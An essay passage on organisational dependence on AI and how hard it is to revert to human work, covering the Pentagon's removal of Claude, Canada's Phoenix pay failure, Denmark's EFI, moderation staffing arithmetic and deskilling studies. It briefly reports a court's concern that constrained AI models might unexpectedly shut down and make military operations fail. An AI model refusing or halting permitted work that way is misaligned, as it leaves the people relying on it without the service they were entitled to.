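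Many users did not want to stop using Claude. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters, for a story in Air Force Times, that it was better than the alternatives. One contractor complained that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift through data. Maven contained prompts and workflows made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software.

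A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to create new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Dixit's theory predicts this behaviour. A settlement would have made the whole expense unnecessary, so each month's delay had some value to the agency. Officials and contractors also wondered whether to move fully to a rival or to leave in a way that would let them return quickly. Keeping the option to return presumably makes the change less thorough.

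By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model was two weeks old, so parts of the agency had evidently been using it more than three months after the order to stop.

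The end-of-August deadline passed with the work unfinished. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified AI workload had moved (Constantin 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

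On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, which made an early return to Claude much less likely. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, which made dependence on the system part of the argument for removing it.

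The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report based on the BBC's, attributes a delay of about two months to the number of systems that contained Claude, including Maven. The delay was closer to five weeks when measured from the end of August to the announcement.

Several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran, according to a Taiwanese report by 吳 (2026), *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. This appears to conflict with Michael's statement that Maven, one of the main systems through which the military used Claude for intelligence, had moved off Claude months earlier. The two accounts could both be true, because 吳 does not name Maven as the system in use in October, and Michael had said that about a tenth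 of the classified work was still to move. Palantir may also have switched Maven's main functions to other models while some units kept using older workflows. Michael had a reason to present the removal as nearly finished, while people who disliked the order had a reason to stress how much remained. The overall end date is therefore more certain than the date on which Claude left Maven.

### How the forecasts compared with the outcome

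Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest forecast, telling Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The whole removal took a little over seven months from the order to the announcement. Another contractor's forecast that recertification would take "months" was closer.

Saunders was describing how long certification could take, and may have been right about the normal procedure. But a department at war, under a presidential order, can give an approval priority. OpenAI had also signed its agreement on the first day, and other suppliers were in place by the summer. Even so, the case is a reason for caution about forecasts from people who know a system well. They can list everything that has to change, but they may assume it will change at the usual speed, and those who like the system have little reason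 to look for shortcuts. Forecasts of the cost of taking lead out of petrol were too high for similar reasons.

Officials' optimistic claims should be treated with the same caution. Michael told reporters that the transition had "been great" and that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Reuters' contractor had said nearly the opposite about Grok's quality, although the models may have improved in between. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was worth four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the department's unclassified AI platform, which allowed no home-made agents and had no access to email, so the comparison is not a fair test of the replacement models.

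None of these accounts gives a total cost, so an outsider cannot check the decision against the exit rule. The two sides probably disagreed more about the yearly loss than about the exit cost, so better estimates of the cost of integration would not have settled the argument. Hegseth saw a supplier that could restrict lawful military uses as a serious continuing harm, worth almost any one-off expense to end. Many users thought Claude was the best tool they had, so they saw no loss in keeping it.

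Using several suppliers seems to make it easier to replace one. O'Brien and Toropin report that Lockheed Martin, the defence manufacturer, expected minimal effects from the order because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models for any part of its work. The company made this prediction about itself within a week of the order, but the reasoning is sound. Michael similarly called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

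The Pentagon replaced one AI system with others of the same kind, so its seven months reflect the difficulty of switching systems and are little guide to how long the same offices would need to do the work with people alone. The only staff recorded as reverting to older methods in the episode went back to Excel, and nobody reported how much slower they were, how many mistakes they made or how long they could have kept it up. Claude had been on the classified networks for only about fifteen months when the order came, so many of these analysts had presumably done the same searches by hand before it arrived.

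## What is missing when there is nothing to go back to?

The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel still had the program, the data and presumably some memory of doing the work by hand. Other institutions have lost much of that. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum explains how this happens. He argues that a computer becomes indispensable once it is so entangled with a structure that it "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure" (quoted in Nicholas Carr, *Eliza's world*, Rough Type).

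He thought postwar society could have survived without computers, but American government, business and industry adopted them so eagerly that society soon took a form that depended on them. He admitted that the first half of this argument is "virtually a tautology", because anything an institution cannot remove without collapsing is indispensable by definition. The tautology leaves open what has disappeared by the time the computer is indispensable, and whether the computer's arrival was enough to make it disappear.

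### What a fallback is made of

To go back to answering letters by hand, the imaginary insurance office needs more than clerks. The clerks need a procedure, such as rules on which claims a senior colleague must sign. They also need records they can use without the model. If the office has spent three years deleting customers' letters and keeping only the model's summaries, the clerks may have to ask people to write in again. The office needs the old letter-writing software installed and licensed, and it needs suppliers, such as the firm that used to maintain that software. It also needs legal permission, because a regulator may since have required a log of every decision in a format that only the new system produces.

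The office needs all of these, so losing one can make the others useless. Forty skilled clerks cannot settle a claim without its file, and complete files are no help if nobody knows the rules.

The parts also take different amounts of time to rebuild, and some have to wait for others. Suppose the office needs two weeks to reinstall the software, two months to write down the procedure and three months to recruit. Training takes another two months and cannot start until the recruits and the procedure are both ready. The restoration time, meaning the time needed to bring a non-AI path up to the minimum acceptable service, is then five months. Reinstalling the software in a day would not shorten it. But if the one clerk who remembered the procedure has retired, and working it out from old letters takes a year, the restoration time rises to fourteen months, because recruits who arrive in month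 three cannot start training until month twelve.

Two public systems that failed in the 2010s show how this works in practice. Both automated office work that people had done before, though neither was a modern AI system. Auditors recorded much of what went wrong in both cases.

### How Canada lost its old payroll

In 2009 the Canadian government began to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government budgeted 310 million Canadian dollars and expected to save about 70 million a year. One project moved the payroll work of 46 departments to a new Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and a second replaced the old software with a customised commercial product called Phoenix.

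Most of the savings depended on cutting pay advisers, the specialists who enter changes to people's pay and correct errors. The 46 departments eliminated about 1,200 of these positions, and the Pay Centre employed 460 advisers and 90 support staff in their place. The work was complex, with more than 80,000 pay rules spread over dozens of union agreements. Some project executives underestimated it, dismissing the change as "replacing a giant calculator", according to Goss Gilroy's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, an independent study for the government.

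The staff left before the government retired the software. In October 2014 it told over 700 advisers that it would cut their positions on 1 April 2016. Many found other jobs early, many more did not want to move to Miramichi, and they had no formal way to pass on what they knew. Goss Gilroy heard that a newcomer can need several years to master federal pay.

A shortage of experienced advisers was reducing capacity before Phoenix started. Before the move to Miramichi, each adviser handled 184 employees' files on average. The plan was for advisers to handle 200 each after the move, and 400 once Phoenix was running. In July 2015 they were handling about 150 each, which the Auditor General of Canada attributed largely to a lack of training and experience. The centre could therefore handle about 69,000 of the 92,000 files it had already taken on, a quarter less than planned, even though the old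 software was still working.

In February 2016 the consulting firm Gartner advised the government to start with a few departments with simple pay, and to run the old system in parallel in case Phoenix failed. The executives in charge of Phoenix did not consider this advice before the launch. Two weeks before Gartner reported, the project's representatives had warned senior officials that waiting was also risky, because the government did not have enough money or advisers to keep the old system running.

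The shortage of money was a problem of cost, and the project's managers never formally asked for more because they did not think they would get it. The shortage of advisers was partly a legal problem, because cancelling or delaying the job cuts would have breached terms the government had agreed with the unions. Goss Gilroy notes, however, that the most senior officials could have sought an exception. The officials who made keeping the old system sound close to impossible also wanted to launch on schedule. In January 2016 that system was still paying people, so keeping it for another year would have been expensive and legally awkward but probably not impossible.

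Phoenix went live in 34 departments on 24 February and in the other 67 on 21 April. The contingency plan was less than two weeks old at the first launch, and nobody had tested it. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix kept running while staff dealt with the problem. The plan was a "fictional fallback", one that exists only on paper. The department in charge took four months to recognise that the pay problems were serious, and by then every department had moved to Phoenix.

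### What Canadian officials could still do

openparliament.ca carries testimony from Judy Foote, the minister responsible at the time, who said officials had told her "there was no going back". They explained that the government had moved on to different systems and that the advisers had left or taken other jobs. Foote had an obvious interest in showing that she had no choice. PIPSC's *Top 4 questions on Phoenix*, from a union that represents federal professionals, blames the previous government for dismantling the old system and firing its staff before the launch. The union was campaigning on the issue, and its account skips over the fact that the old system was still in use early in 2016. However, the department that ran the project broadly agrees with both of them. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* accepts that the project reduced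 capacity too early and left "no viable path to revert".

Officials could not go back to the old system, so they put more people to work on the new one. They opened temporary pay offices, paid emergency salary advances and trained staff in other departments to enter pay data. Outstanding pay requests still rose from 95,600 just before the launch to 494,500 in June 2017, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). About half of employees had an error in their 19 April 2017 pay. By then the government had hired, reassigned or planned to add nearly 1,400 people, more than the 1,200 positions it had eliminated.

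A later minister, Anita Anand, told parliamentarians that the government had rebuilt its capacity to over 2,000 advisers (openparliament.ca). That is about as many as all departments together had employed before centralisation. This did not restore the old service, because many of the new advisers lacked experience, the written procedures were incomplete, and advisers could not get into parts of Phoenix for about half of each pay cycle. As a rough comparison, the departments outside the Pay Centre had kept about 800 advisers of their own, yet error rates rose across the whole government, which suggests that staff alone were not enough.

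Statistics Canada did better by keeping its existing pay system and using it, instead of Phoenix, to pay the temporary workers on its 2016 census.

Ten years after launching its Phoenix pay system, Canada was still recovering. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) reports that 206,000 transactions were waiting at the Pay Centre in March 2026, 92,000 of them more than a year old. The queue had shrunk by 65 percent from its peak in January 2018, and average pay accuracy had reached 98.4 percent. The first organisations should move to a replacement, Dayforce, in 2027 or 2028.

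A senior official estimated the cost of fixing the Phoenix problems at about 5.1 billion dollars, more than seventy years of the project's promised savings (Canadian Press, 2025). The Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* reports a preliminary estimate of over 4.2 billion dollars more for Dayforce.

The missing fallback caused only some of this. Phoenix also had serious faults because its managers had removed or postponed more than 100 functions to stay within budget and had cancelled the only pilot. A working fallback would have let the government stop using the software while repairing it. Even with better management after the launch, recovery might have been slow. A new payroll system failed in 2010 at Queensland Health, an Australian state health department with 78,000 employees. Managers had a full recovery plan within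 four months, but eight years later they were still dealing with the consequences and had spent over 1.2 billion Canadian dollars.

### How Denmark switched off its debt collector

Denmark turned off its failed system, which Canada could not do. EFI (Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem, "one common collection system") was meant to automate the collection of unpaid taxes, fines and other public debts. SKAT, the tax authority, started the project in May 2006. The first part went live in September 2013, according to the *Report on SKAT’s management of arrears* (2014) by Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office. Rigsrevisionen found significant problems with the launch, rising arrears and uncertainty about how much people owed in total.

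SKAT had based its plans for a leaner organisation on EFI long before EFI worked. According to criticism in a document from Folketinget, the Danish parliament, this was one reason SKAT struggled to achieve its planned efficiencies. In a speech published by DTS, a union for tax staff, the speaker described overtime, stress and dismissals in debt collection during the uncertainty over EFI.

The Danish cuts were less clear-cut than the Canadian ones. A minister told Folketinget that some planned efficiencies had not happened because EFI was late. Denmark was also already adding staff back while the system was only late. The 2012 budget gave SKAT 260 more full-time posts for assessing and collecting tax from businesses, partly because of the delays to EFI, according to another Folketinget document.

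The consulting firm Accenture then examined EFI and a companion system, DMI. Its draft report described functional faults so fundamental that nobody could ever repair them, according to the Danish news service DKNYT. Accenture advised SKAT to stop using both systems in the short term and consider replacing them in the long term. SKAT shut EFI down in 2015, after spending several hundred million kroner on it.

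After EFI was switched off, officials could not simply work through the cases by hand, because some debts had already lapsed and many of the remaining records were wrong. Public debts lapse if the authority misses a legal deadline, and DKNYT reports that SKAT accidentally let about 1.3 billion kroner lapse in 2014 alone, including nearly 900 million in unpaid tax. In the 2021–22 parliamentary session, a minister told Folketinget that repairing debt collection had proved more complex than the government first assumed, because large parts of the debt records contained errors beyond the problem of lapsed debts. Staff had to clean up the records to make sure that collection was lawful.

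Denmark therefore lacked, above all, usable records and the legal right to act that came with them. Another hundred collectors could have helped check the records, but they could not lawfully have pursued a debt that had lapsed or that nobody could establish. Canada could hire a pay adviser within months and train one within a few years, whereas Denmark was still correcting its debt records more than six years after the shutdown.

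The Danish case also counts against the strongest part of Weizenbaum's claim. Removing EFI did not fatally impair the Danish state, which kept running while many debts went uncollected. A government can go much less time without a working payroll system, because employees notice a missing salary within days.

### Code that outlives the system that wrote it

EFI's faulty records outlasted EFI, and software written by an AI system also remains after the system is withdrawn. A company that stops using a coding model keeps every program the model wrote and still depends on those programs to calculate premiums or schedule deliveries.

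Difficulties begin when somebody has to change a program, perhaps because of a new tax rate or a security hole. A person who wrote the code can often explain why an odd-looking line is there. If a model wrote it and a programmer accepted it without studying it, nobody in the company has ever known the reason. This differs from the case of Canada's pay advisers, who had the knowledge and took it with them when they left.

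An organisation can have a program's code without understanding it, and working out what the code does can be slow even when people wrote it. Phoenix had about 200 custom programs for handling pay rules and exchanging data with other systems, and the department decided it had to analyse all of them to find the sources of pay errors. The Auditor General of Canada found that it started in March 2017 and had finished six by the end of June. At that rate, analysing all 200 would have taken around ten years. The analysts would presumably have become faster with practice, and Canadian pay rules are unusually complicated, so this rate is a poor basis for forecasts about other software.

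In some ways code is easier to recover than Denmark's debt records. Programmers often inherit strangers' code, and they can run it on test cases to see what it does. If the company is allowed to use another supplier's model, that model can probably explain most of the code. The company can also have the old model write explanations and tests before the model is withdrawn, if the company gets more notice than Fable 5's users did.

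Whether the company can trust the code the model has already written depends on why it is withdrawing the model. If the reason is a price rise, the code is as good as it was before. But if the company has learned that the model leaves security flaws in its work, everything the model wrote is suspect, and the company has to check or replace that too. The Pentagon had a milder version of this problem with the Claude Code workflows in Maven.

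A company can find out fairly cheaply how exposed it is. It can ask a programmer to make a realistic change to an important program that the model wrote, without AI help, and see how long the change takes and what breaks. If the programmer cannot do it, the company may still be able to rewrite the program from a description of what it should do. If nobody wrote such a description, the running program may be the only complete record of the company's rules.

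### Finding the date on which the old way ended

Phoenix was already indispensable on its first morning because the government had spent the previous sixteen months running down the alternative. It was hardly embedded in the government's work yet. Its users were still learning it, and it had no record of good service. Weizenbaum's explanation, in which institutions slowly rebuild themselves around a computer, does not account for this. Canada lost its fallback through a separate decision, which it made to get the full savings in Phoenix's first year.

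A decision of this kind usually leaves a dated document, such as a redundancy notice, a cancelled licence or an order to delete old files. For Phoenix, the advisers got their notices in October 2014, and the notices took effect on 1 April 2016. Between those dates the government could still have kept many of its experienced staff, though this would have cost money and required an exception to the union terms, but afterwards it had to rebuild its workforce.

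Not every loss has such a date. A programming team can come to depend on AI-written code one accepted suggestion at a time, which is closer to what Weizenbaum described, although there may be a day when a manager stopped requiring a person to read each change. People's skills can also fade without anyone deciding that they should. And an old system may be dying anyway. Canada's had high staff turnover, and the department had described it as "close to imminent collapse" by 2010. (It kept paying people for about six more years, so that warning also needed checking.)

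Where there is a separate decision, an organisation can postpone it. Canada could have launched Phoenix and kept its advisers until the new system had worked for a year or two. Goss Gilroy thought a realistic plan would have allowed for higher costs in the first year, with some advisers staying on in their departments. The government is trying something similar with Dayforce. Before each launch, Public Services and Procurement Canada plans to compare Dayforce's results with the old system's over several pay periods, and it is designing a way back to the old systems in case of trouble. But running two payrolls at once is expensive. In January 2026 the department shortened the move to Dayforce by about three years, partly because of that expense, according to the Auditor General of Canada.

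## When is there too much work for people to take back?

Canada could eventually rebuild its pool of pay advisers because the number of people on the government's payroll limits how much work there is. Many AI deployments have no such limit, and some handle far more work than their operators ever gave to people. Simple division gives a first estimate of how serious this scale dependence is.

### How many people the work needs

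Let *V* be the number of items of work that arrive each day, *p* the number that one person can finish in a day, and *N* the number of people needed. Then

*N* = *V* / *p*.

If only *S* people are available, and *S* is smaller than *N*, the backlog grows each day by

*V* − *S* × *p*.

The imaginary insurance office receives 4,000 letters a week, and its six remaining clerks can each answer 100, so the backlog grows by 3,400 letters a week. If hiring the other 34 clerks takes 17 weeks, the backlog will have reached 57,800 letters by the time they start.

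Forty clerks can keep up with new letters but can never reduce the backlog. If they answer letters in order of arrival, each new one waits more than 14 weeks, although the law in this example allows eight. With 50 clerks, the office could clear 1,000 old letters a week, but catching up would still take more than a year. After a gap in staffing, the office therefore needs more people than it had before it adopted the model.

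Even with no backlog, exactly *N* people are too few, because work arrives unevenly. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation that Facebook uses to plan its human review of posts. In one example, a group of reviewers has 1,660 hours available and 1,601 hours of work, and the average post gets a decision after 189 seconds. Giving the group 3 percent more work raises the average to 1,343 seconds, about seven times as long. The example is illustrative, so the pattern matters more than the exact times.

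### Robotaxis and video moderation

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. If a human driver completes 80 rides in a 40-hour week, replacing the AI system would take 500,000 / 80 = 6,250 drivers. If long trips and quiet periods cut that to 50 rides, it would take 10,000.

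Either number is large for one company but small for a group of big cities. Most adults can drive, and other ride-hailing firms already have drivers, cars and an app. Waymo's passengers could probably switch to a competitor the same evening, though they might wait longer and pay more. Waymo itself might not survive paying 6,250 drivers.

Moderation on the video platform TikTok is much harder to hand back to people. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish how much content they restrict and how many moderators they employ. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them with no human review, and had 3,738 moderators there. Automated systems therefore made about 98 million of those removals.

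The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) interviewed a TikTok moderator in Colombia whose target was 900 videos a day, at about 15 seconds each. If moderators met that target and worked 110 days in a half-year, each would review 99,000 videos, so about 990 extra moderators could make the 98 million decisions. TikTok has cut more moderators than that since 2024, when it reported having 6,354 in the EU.

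However, this sum counts only what TikTok took down, and people replacing the system would also have to review the videos that stay up. TikTok's existing moderators made about 6 million removals in the half-year, or roughly 15 each per working day. They evidently spend most of their time on material they leave up, or on cases that take much longer than 15 seconds.

TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or about 0.5 percent of everything uploaded, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Uploads therefore came to about 35 billion in three months. If each moderator watched 900 videos a day for 55 working days, watching them all would take about 700,000 moderators. The EU has roughly 17 percent of TikTok's users, by Social Media Today's figures. If it also has 17 percent of uploads, it would need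 about 120,000 moderators, or 32 times as many as TikTok employs there.

This estimate is rough, and the assumed pace is probably too fast. The Colombian moderator once received a disciplinary notice for watching only 700 videos in a shift, and at that rate the EU would need more than 150,000 people. Moderators also can't cover for colleagues who work in languages they don't know. Euronews (2024) found that TikTok's 6,354 moderators included six for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. At 900 videos each, the six Estonian moderators can watch 5,400 a day.

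The official data are also unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares two sets of figures that platforms must provide for the second half of 2025. TikTok sent about 169 million decisions to the EU's public database but counted 259 million in its own report. It marked 91 percent of the database entries as fully automated. If that share holds for both counts, people would need about 1,600 moderators to take over the automated decisions in the database, or about 2,400 for those in TikTok's report. Including the videos that stay up would change the estimate much more than this discrepancy does.

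Totals for all platforms are even less useful here. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion decisions in six months, 43 percent of them fully automated. Maynard points out that Google Shopping made the large majority of the 3.8 billion decisions, nearly all of them about product listings.

### Work that exists because it is cheap

Once an AI system makes a task cheap, its operator usually finds more of it to do. Suppose that three years after installing its model, the insurance office sends 12,000 letters a week. Customers write more often because they get an answer the same day, and the office has started sending progress updates that it would never have paid a clerk to write. Without the model, the office would need 120 clerks to handle this volume, three times as many as it ever employed. It would still need 40 if it went back to the original 4,000 letters.

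TikTok's figures show this kind of growth, but it has several causes. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2024) reports that the platform removed more than 22 million items in the EU in the first half of 2024. Two years later the number was nearly five times as high, with about 40 percent fewer moderators. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok first included comments in its figures for the second half of 2025, which accounts for part of the increase. The number of TikTok users in the EU also grew, from 150 million to 189 million. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the remaining increase comes from extra uploads and how much from more thorough screening.

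Trujillo and colleagues found that moderation decisions at Pinterest, where users collect images on boards, rose from about 0.5 per user in its early database entries to about 2. Half of the restricted posts were more than a year old when Pinterest acted. One possible explanation is that automated tools now search through old posts, work that few companies would pay people to do. The researchers call the increase odd, and a change in how Pinterest reports its decisions could also explain it.

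So an operator can be right that it would need 120 clerks now, and a critic can also be right that it managed with 40 before. The present volume is an unfair standard if it includes work that nobody would miss, such as the progress updates.

The volume of work before the AI system can also be an unfair measure, because it may understate how much people would have to take back. Waymo's passengers may have sold their cars, and the insurance office may have closed its telephone line because replies by letter had become so quick. Some new work also comes from outside and will keep arriving after the AI system stops. If TikTok switched off its moderation models, people would still upload billions of videos, many of them presumably made with AI.

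The earlier service may also have been poor. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, studied a full day of public posts on Twitter in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought it. They had native speakers label 540,000 tweets and checked five months later which were still online. About 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still there. A platform that went back to that standard would leave most hateful posts online.

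The fairest comparison probably uses the volume of work that people now rely on. In the insurance office, that might be the original 4,000 letters plus 1,000 from customers who used to telephone, which would take 50 clerks. Estimating this volume requires asking customers what they would do without each kind of letter, because the operator's records don't show that.

### When people are too slow

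Adding staff does not help when each item must be finished faster than one person can do it. Suppose a bank must approve or refuse a card payment within two seconds, and an analyst needs a minute to examine one. With thirty times as many analysts, the bank can examine thirty times as many payments, but each answer still arrives 58 seconds late. *V* / *p* still gives a number of staff in such cases, but that many people could not do the work on time.

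The bank can sometimes give itself more time to check a payment. It can hold a large transfer for an hour while someone reviews it, or let small payments through and investigate afterwards. But holding every payment would leave shoppers waiting at the till. The bank could also use ordinary software with fixed rules, such as refusing any payment above a set limit from a new device. This would be fast enough but would probably miss more fraud and refuse more honest customers, so the bank depends on AI only for the extra accuracy.

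Cyber defence may be heading towards the same kind of dependence. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using AI agents built on tools that security testers had designed to find weaknesses. These agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They can now find a forgotten access key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

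A human team that needs an hour to respond to an alarm may be too late to stop a fast attacker, so the obvious answer is a defence that works equally fast. Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of AI agents that find and contain breaches in real time. An organisation that came to rely on these agents could not replace them with more analysts.

Yet the NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it had seen. For now, most organisations can therefore reduce their need to respond quickly through ordinary maintenance, such as removing old keys and installing updates, which people can do over days or weeks before an attack starts. David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, had recently warned that ideas for autonomous AI defence were not yet mature enough to rely on.

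The NCSC can describe only the attacks it knows about, and it noted that today's agents are easy to detect but that later ones may be stealthier. Good practice also takes a lot of work. A large organisation may have thousands of systems to update, and it has less time to do so if attackers find each weakness sooner. It may then want AI to help with the maintenance, which would create the same staffing problem in another department.

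### Making the work smaller

An organisation without enough people can try to reduce the volume of work, choose which items to do, or make each item quicker. It can reduce the volume by rationing what it accepts. The insurance office could accept only one letter per claim, and a platform could limit how many videos each account posts. Small cuts are tolerable, but uploads would have to fall by about 97 percent for TikTok's present EU moderators to watch every video. Rationing also fails when the organisation doesn't control what arrives. A bank can limit how many payments its customers make, but not how many attacks it faces.

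Triage doesn't reduce the amount of work, but it puts the most important items first. Tonneau and colleagues found that it can work well for hate speech. The AI models they tested were too inaccurate to remove tweets without human review, but they ranked tweets well enough that about half of all hateful ones fell within the 3.2 percent with the highest scores. In a simulation, moderators read the tweets that scored highest for predicted hate and early engagement. At the staffing levels Twitter had reported, this prevented only 24.5 percent of exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a good result in German, while a similar result in Arabic required at least ten times as many.

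The ranking in that study came from AI, though, so an organisation that has to withdraw its AI system may also lose its means of triage. Facebook's reviewers also depend on AI. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes how Meta, Facebook's parent company, uses several machine-learning models to flag posts for human review. A platform could replace the ranking with a view count and review a video only once 10,000 people have watched it. That would greatly reduce the work, but it would miss a threat aimed at one person and catch everything else only after 10,000 people had seen it.

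Simpler rules let each person do more. Suppose half the insurance office's letters concern small claims, and it decides to pay all of these without investigation. If a clerk can then answer 300 such letters a week, the office needs 27 clerks instead of 40. But some customers will soon learn to claim just under the limit for small claims. Simple rules work badly in content moderation because the meaning of a post depends on its context. Many of the tweets that the models wrongly scored as hateful were merely rude, and others quoted hateful language without endorsing it. A ban on certain words would remove both kinds of tweet and leave up any hateful tweet that avoided those words.

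Of these remedies, only non-AI software can match an AI system for both volume and speed. Spam filters, spending limits and lists of blocked addresses can check millions of items a day. They work best on problems that people have already seen and described, so they do badly against opponents who keep changing their methods. Somebody also has to keep the rules up to date. A bank that stopped updating its fraud rules when it installed its AI model five years ago can switch them back on within a day, but they will cover only the types of fraud known at that time.

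## Can people relearn what they have stopped doing?

Any estimate of how many people it would take to replace an AI system assumes that each of them can do the work, which is not true under skill dependence. Suppose the imaginary insurance office loses its model and asks each of its six clerks to answer a disputed water-damage claim by hand. By the end of the day, two have written usable letters, and the other four have each failed for a different reason.

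Employees who have to write an insurance letter without the model may struggle for different reasons. One may have joined after the model was introduced and never learned how. Another may have written hundreds of these letters years ago, but the skill has weakened and they now forget to check the policy's exclusions. A third may write a good letter but not trust it, and spend the afternoon looking for someone to approve it. A fourth may be able to finish by lunchtime but hate working without the model and do something else instead.

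Four clerks may fail to produce letters without AI for four different reasons, which a manager who only counts letters won't see. The new clerk needs a teacher, the rusty one needs practice, the doubtful one needs someone to mark a few letters and show that they were fine, and the reluctant one needs a reason to bother, such as better pay. Retraining all four would waste money on the last two. Readers of research on AI and skill can make the same mistake, because studies of different problems are often all labelled "deskilling".

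### Skills that people never learned

Some of the best-known evidence comes from people who were still learning the skill. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which is published by the business school where some of the researchers work. One group practised with GPT Base, a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

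When the researchers took the AI away, the GPT Base students earned exam grades 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented most of this harm. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. These students had learned less mathematics than the control group, not forgotten what they already knew.

According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the model was also right only 51 percent of the time, and most GPT Base students asked it for the answer and copied it down regardless. Some of the damage may therefore have come from practising mistakes. A current model would make far fewer errors in school mathematics, but copying a correct answer may teach a student just as little.

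Professionals can also learn less when AI does the work for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. The AI group was not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports average scores of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the others.

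The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer would need most after taking over code written by a withdrawn model. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people working without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, against one with AI) and had to fix them.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who let it write all their code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent, almost as much as the group without AI. Two who had it generate code and then asked it about that code scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more curious or able. The experiment also covered only one library and about an hour of work, the quiz came straight afterwards,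 and nobody's job depended on the result.

AI does not always hinder learning. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who trained with a code generator did about as well when it was removed as beginners who had trained without one, both immediately and a week later. Their training included modifying code manually, which may explain the result.

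The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. This did not hold for users who had made the rosters of two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. The paper attributes this exception to contests without AI, which screen out people who use it to replace practice rather than support it. An employer could apply the same idea by testing trainees without AI before relying on them as a fallback.

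### Skills that have weakened

Researchers can show that a skill has weakened only in people who once had it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It was switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

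Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before it arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients examined afterwards on days when the AI was off. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

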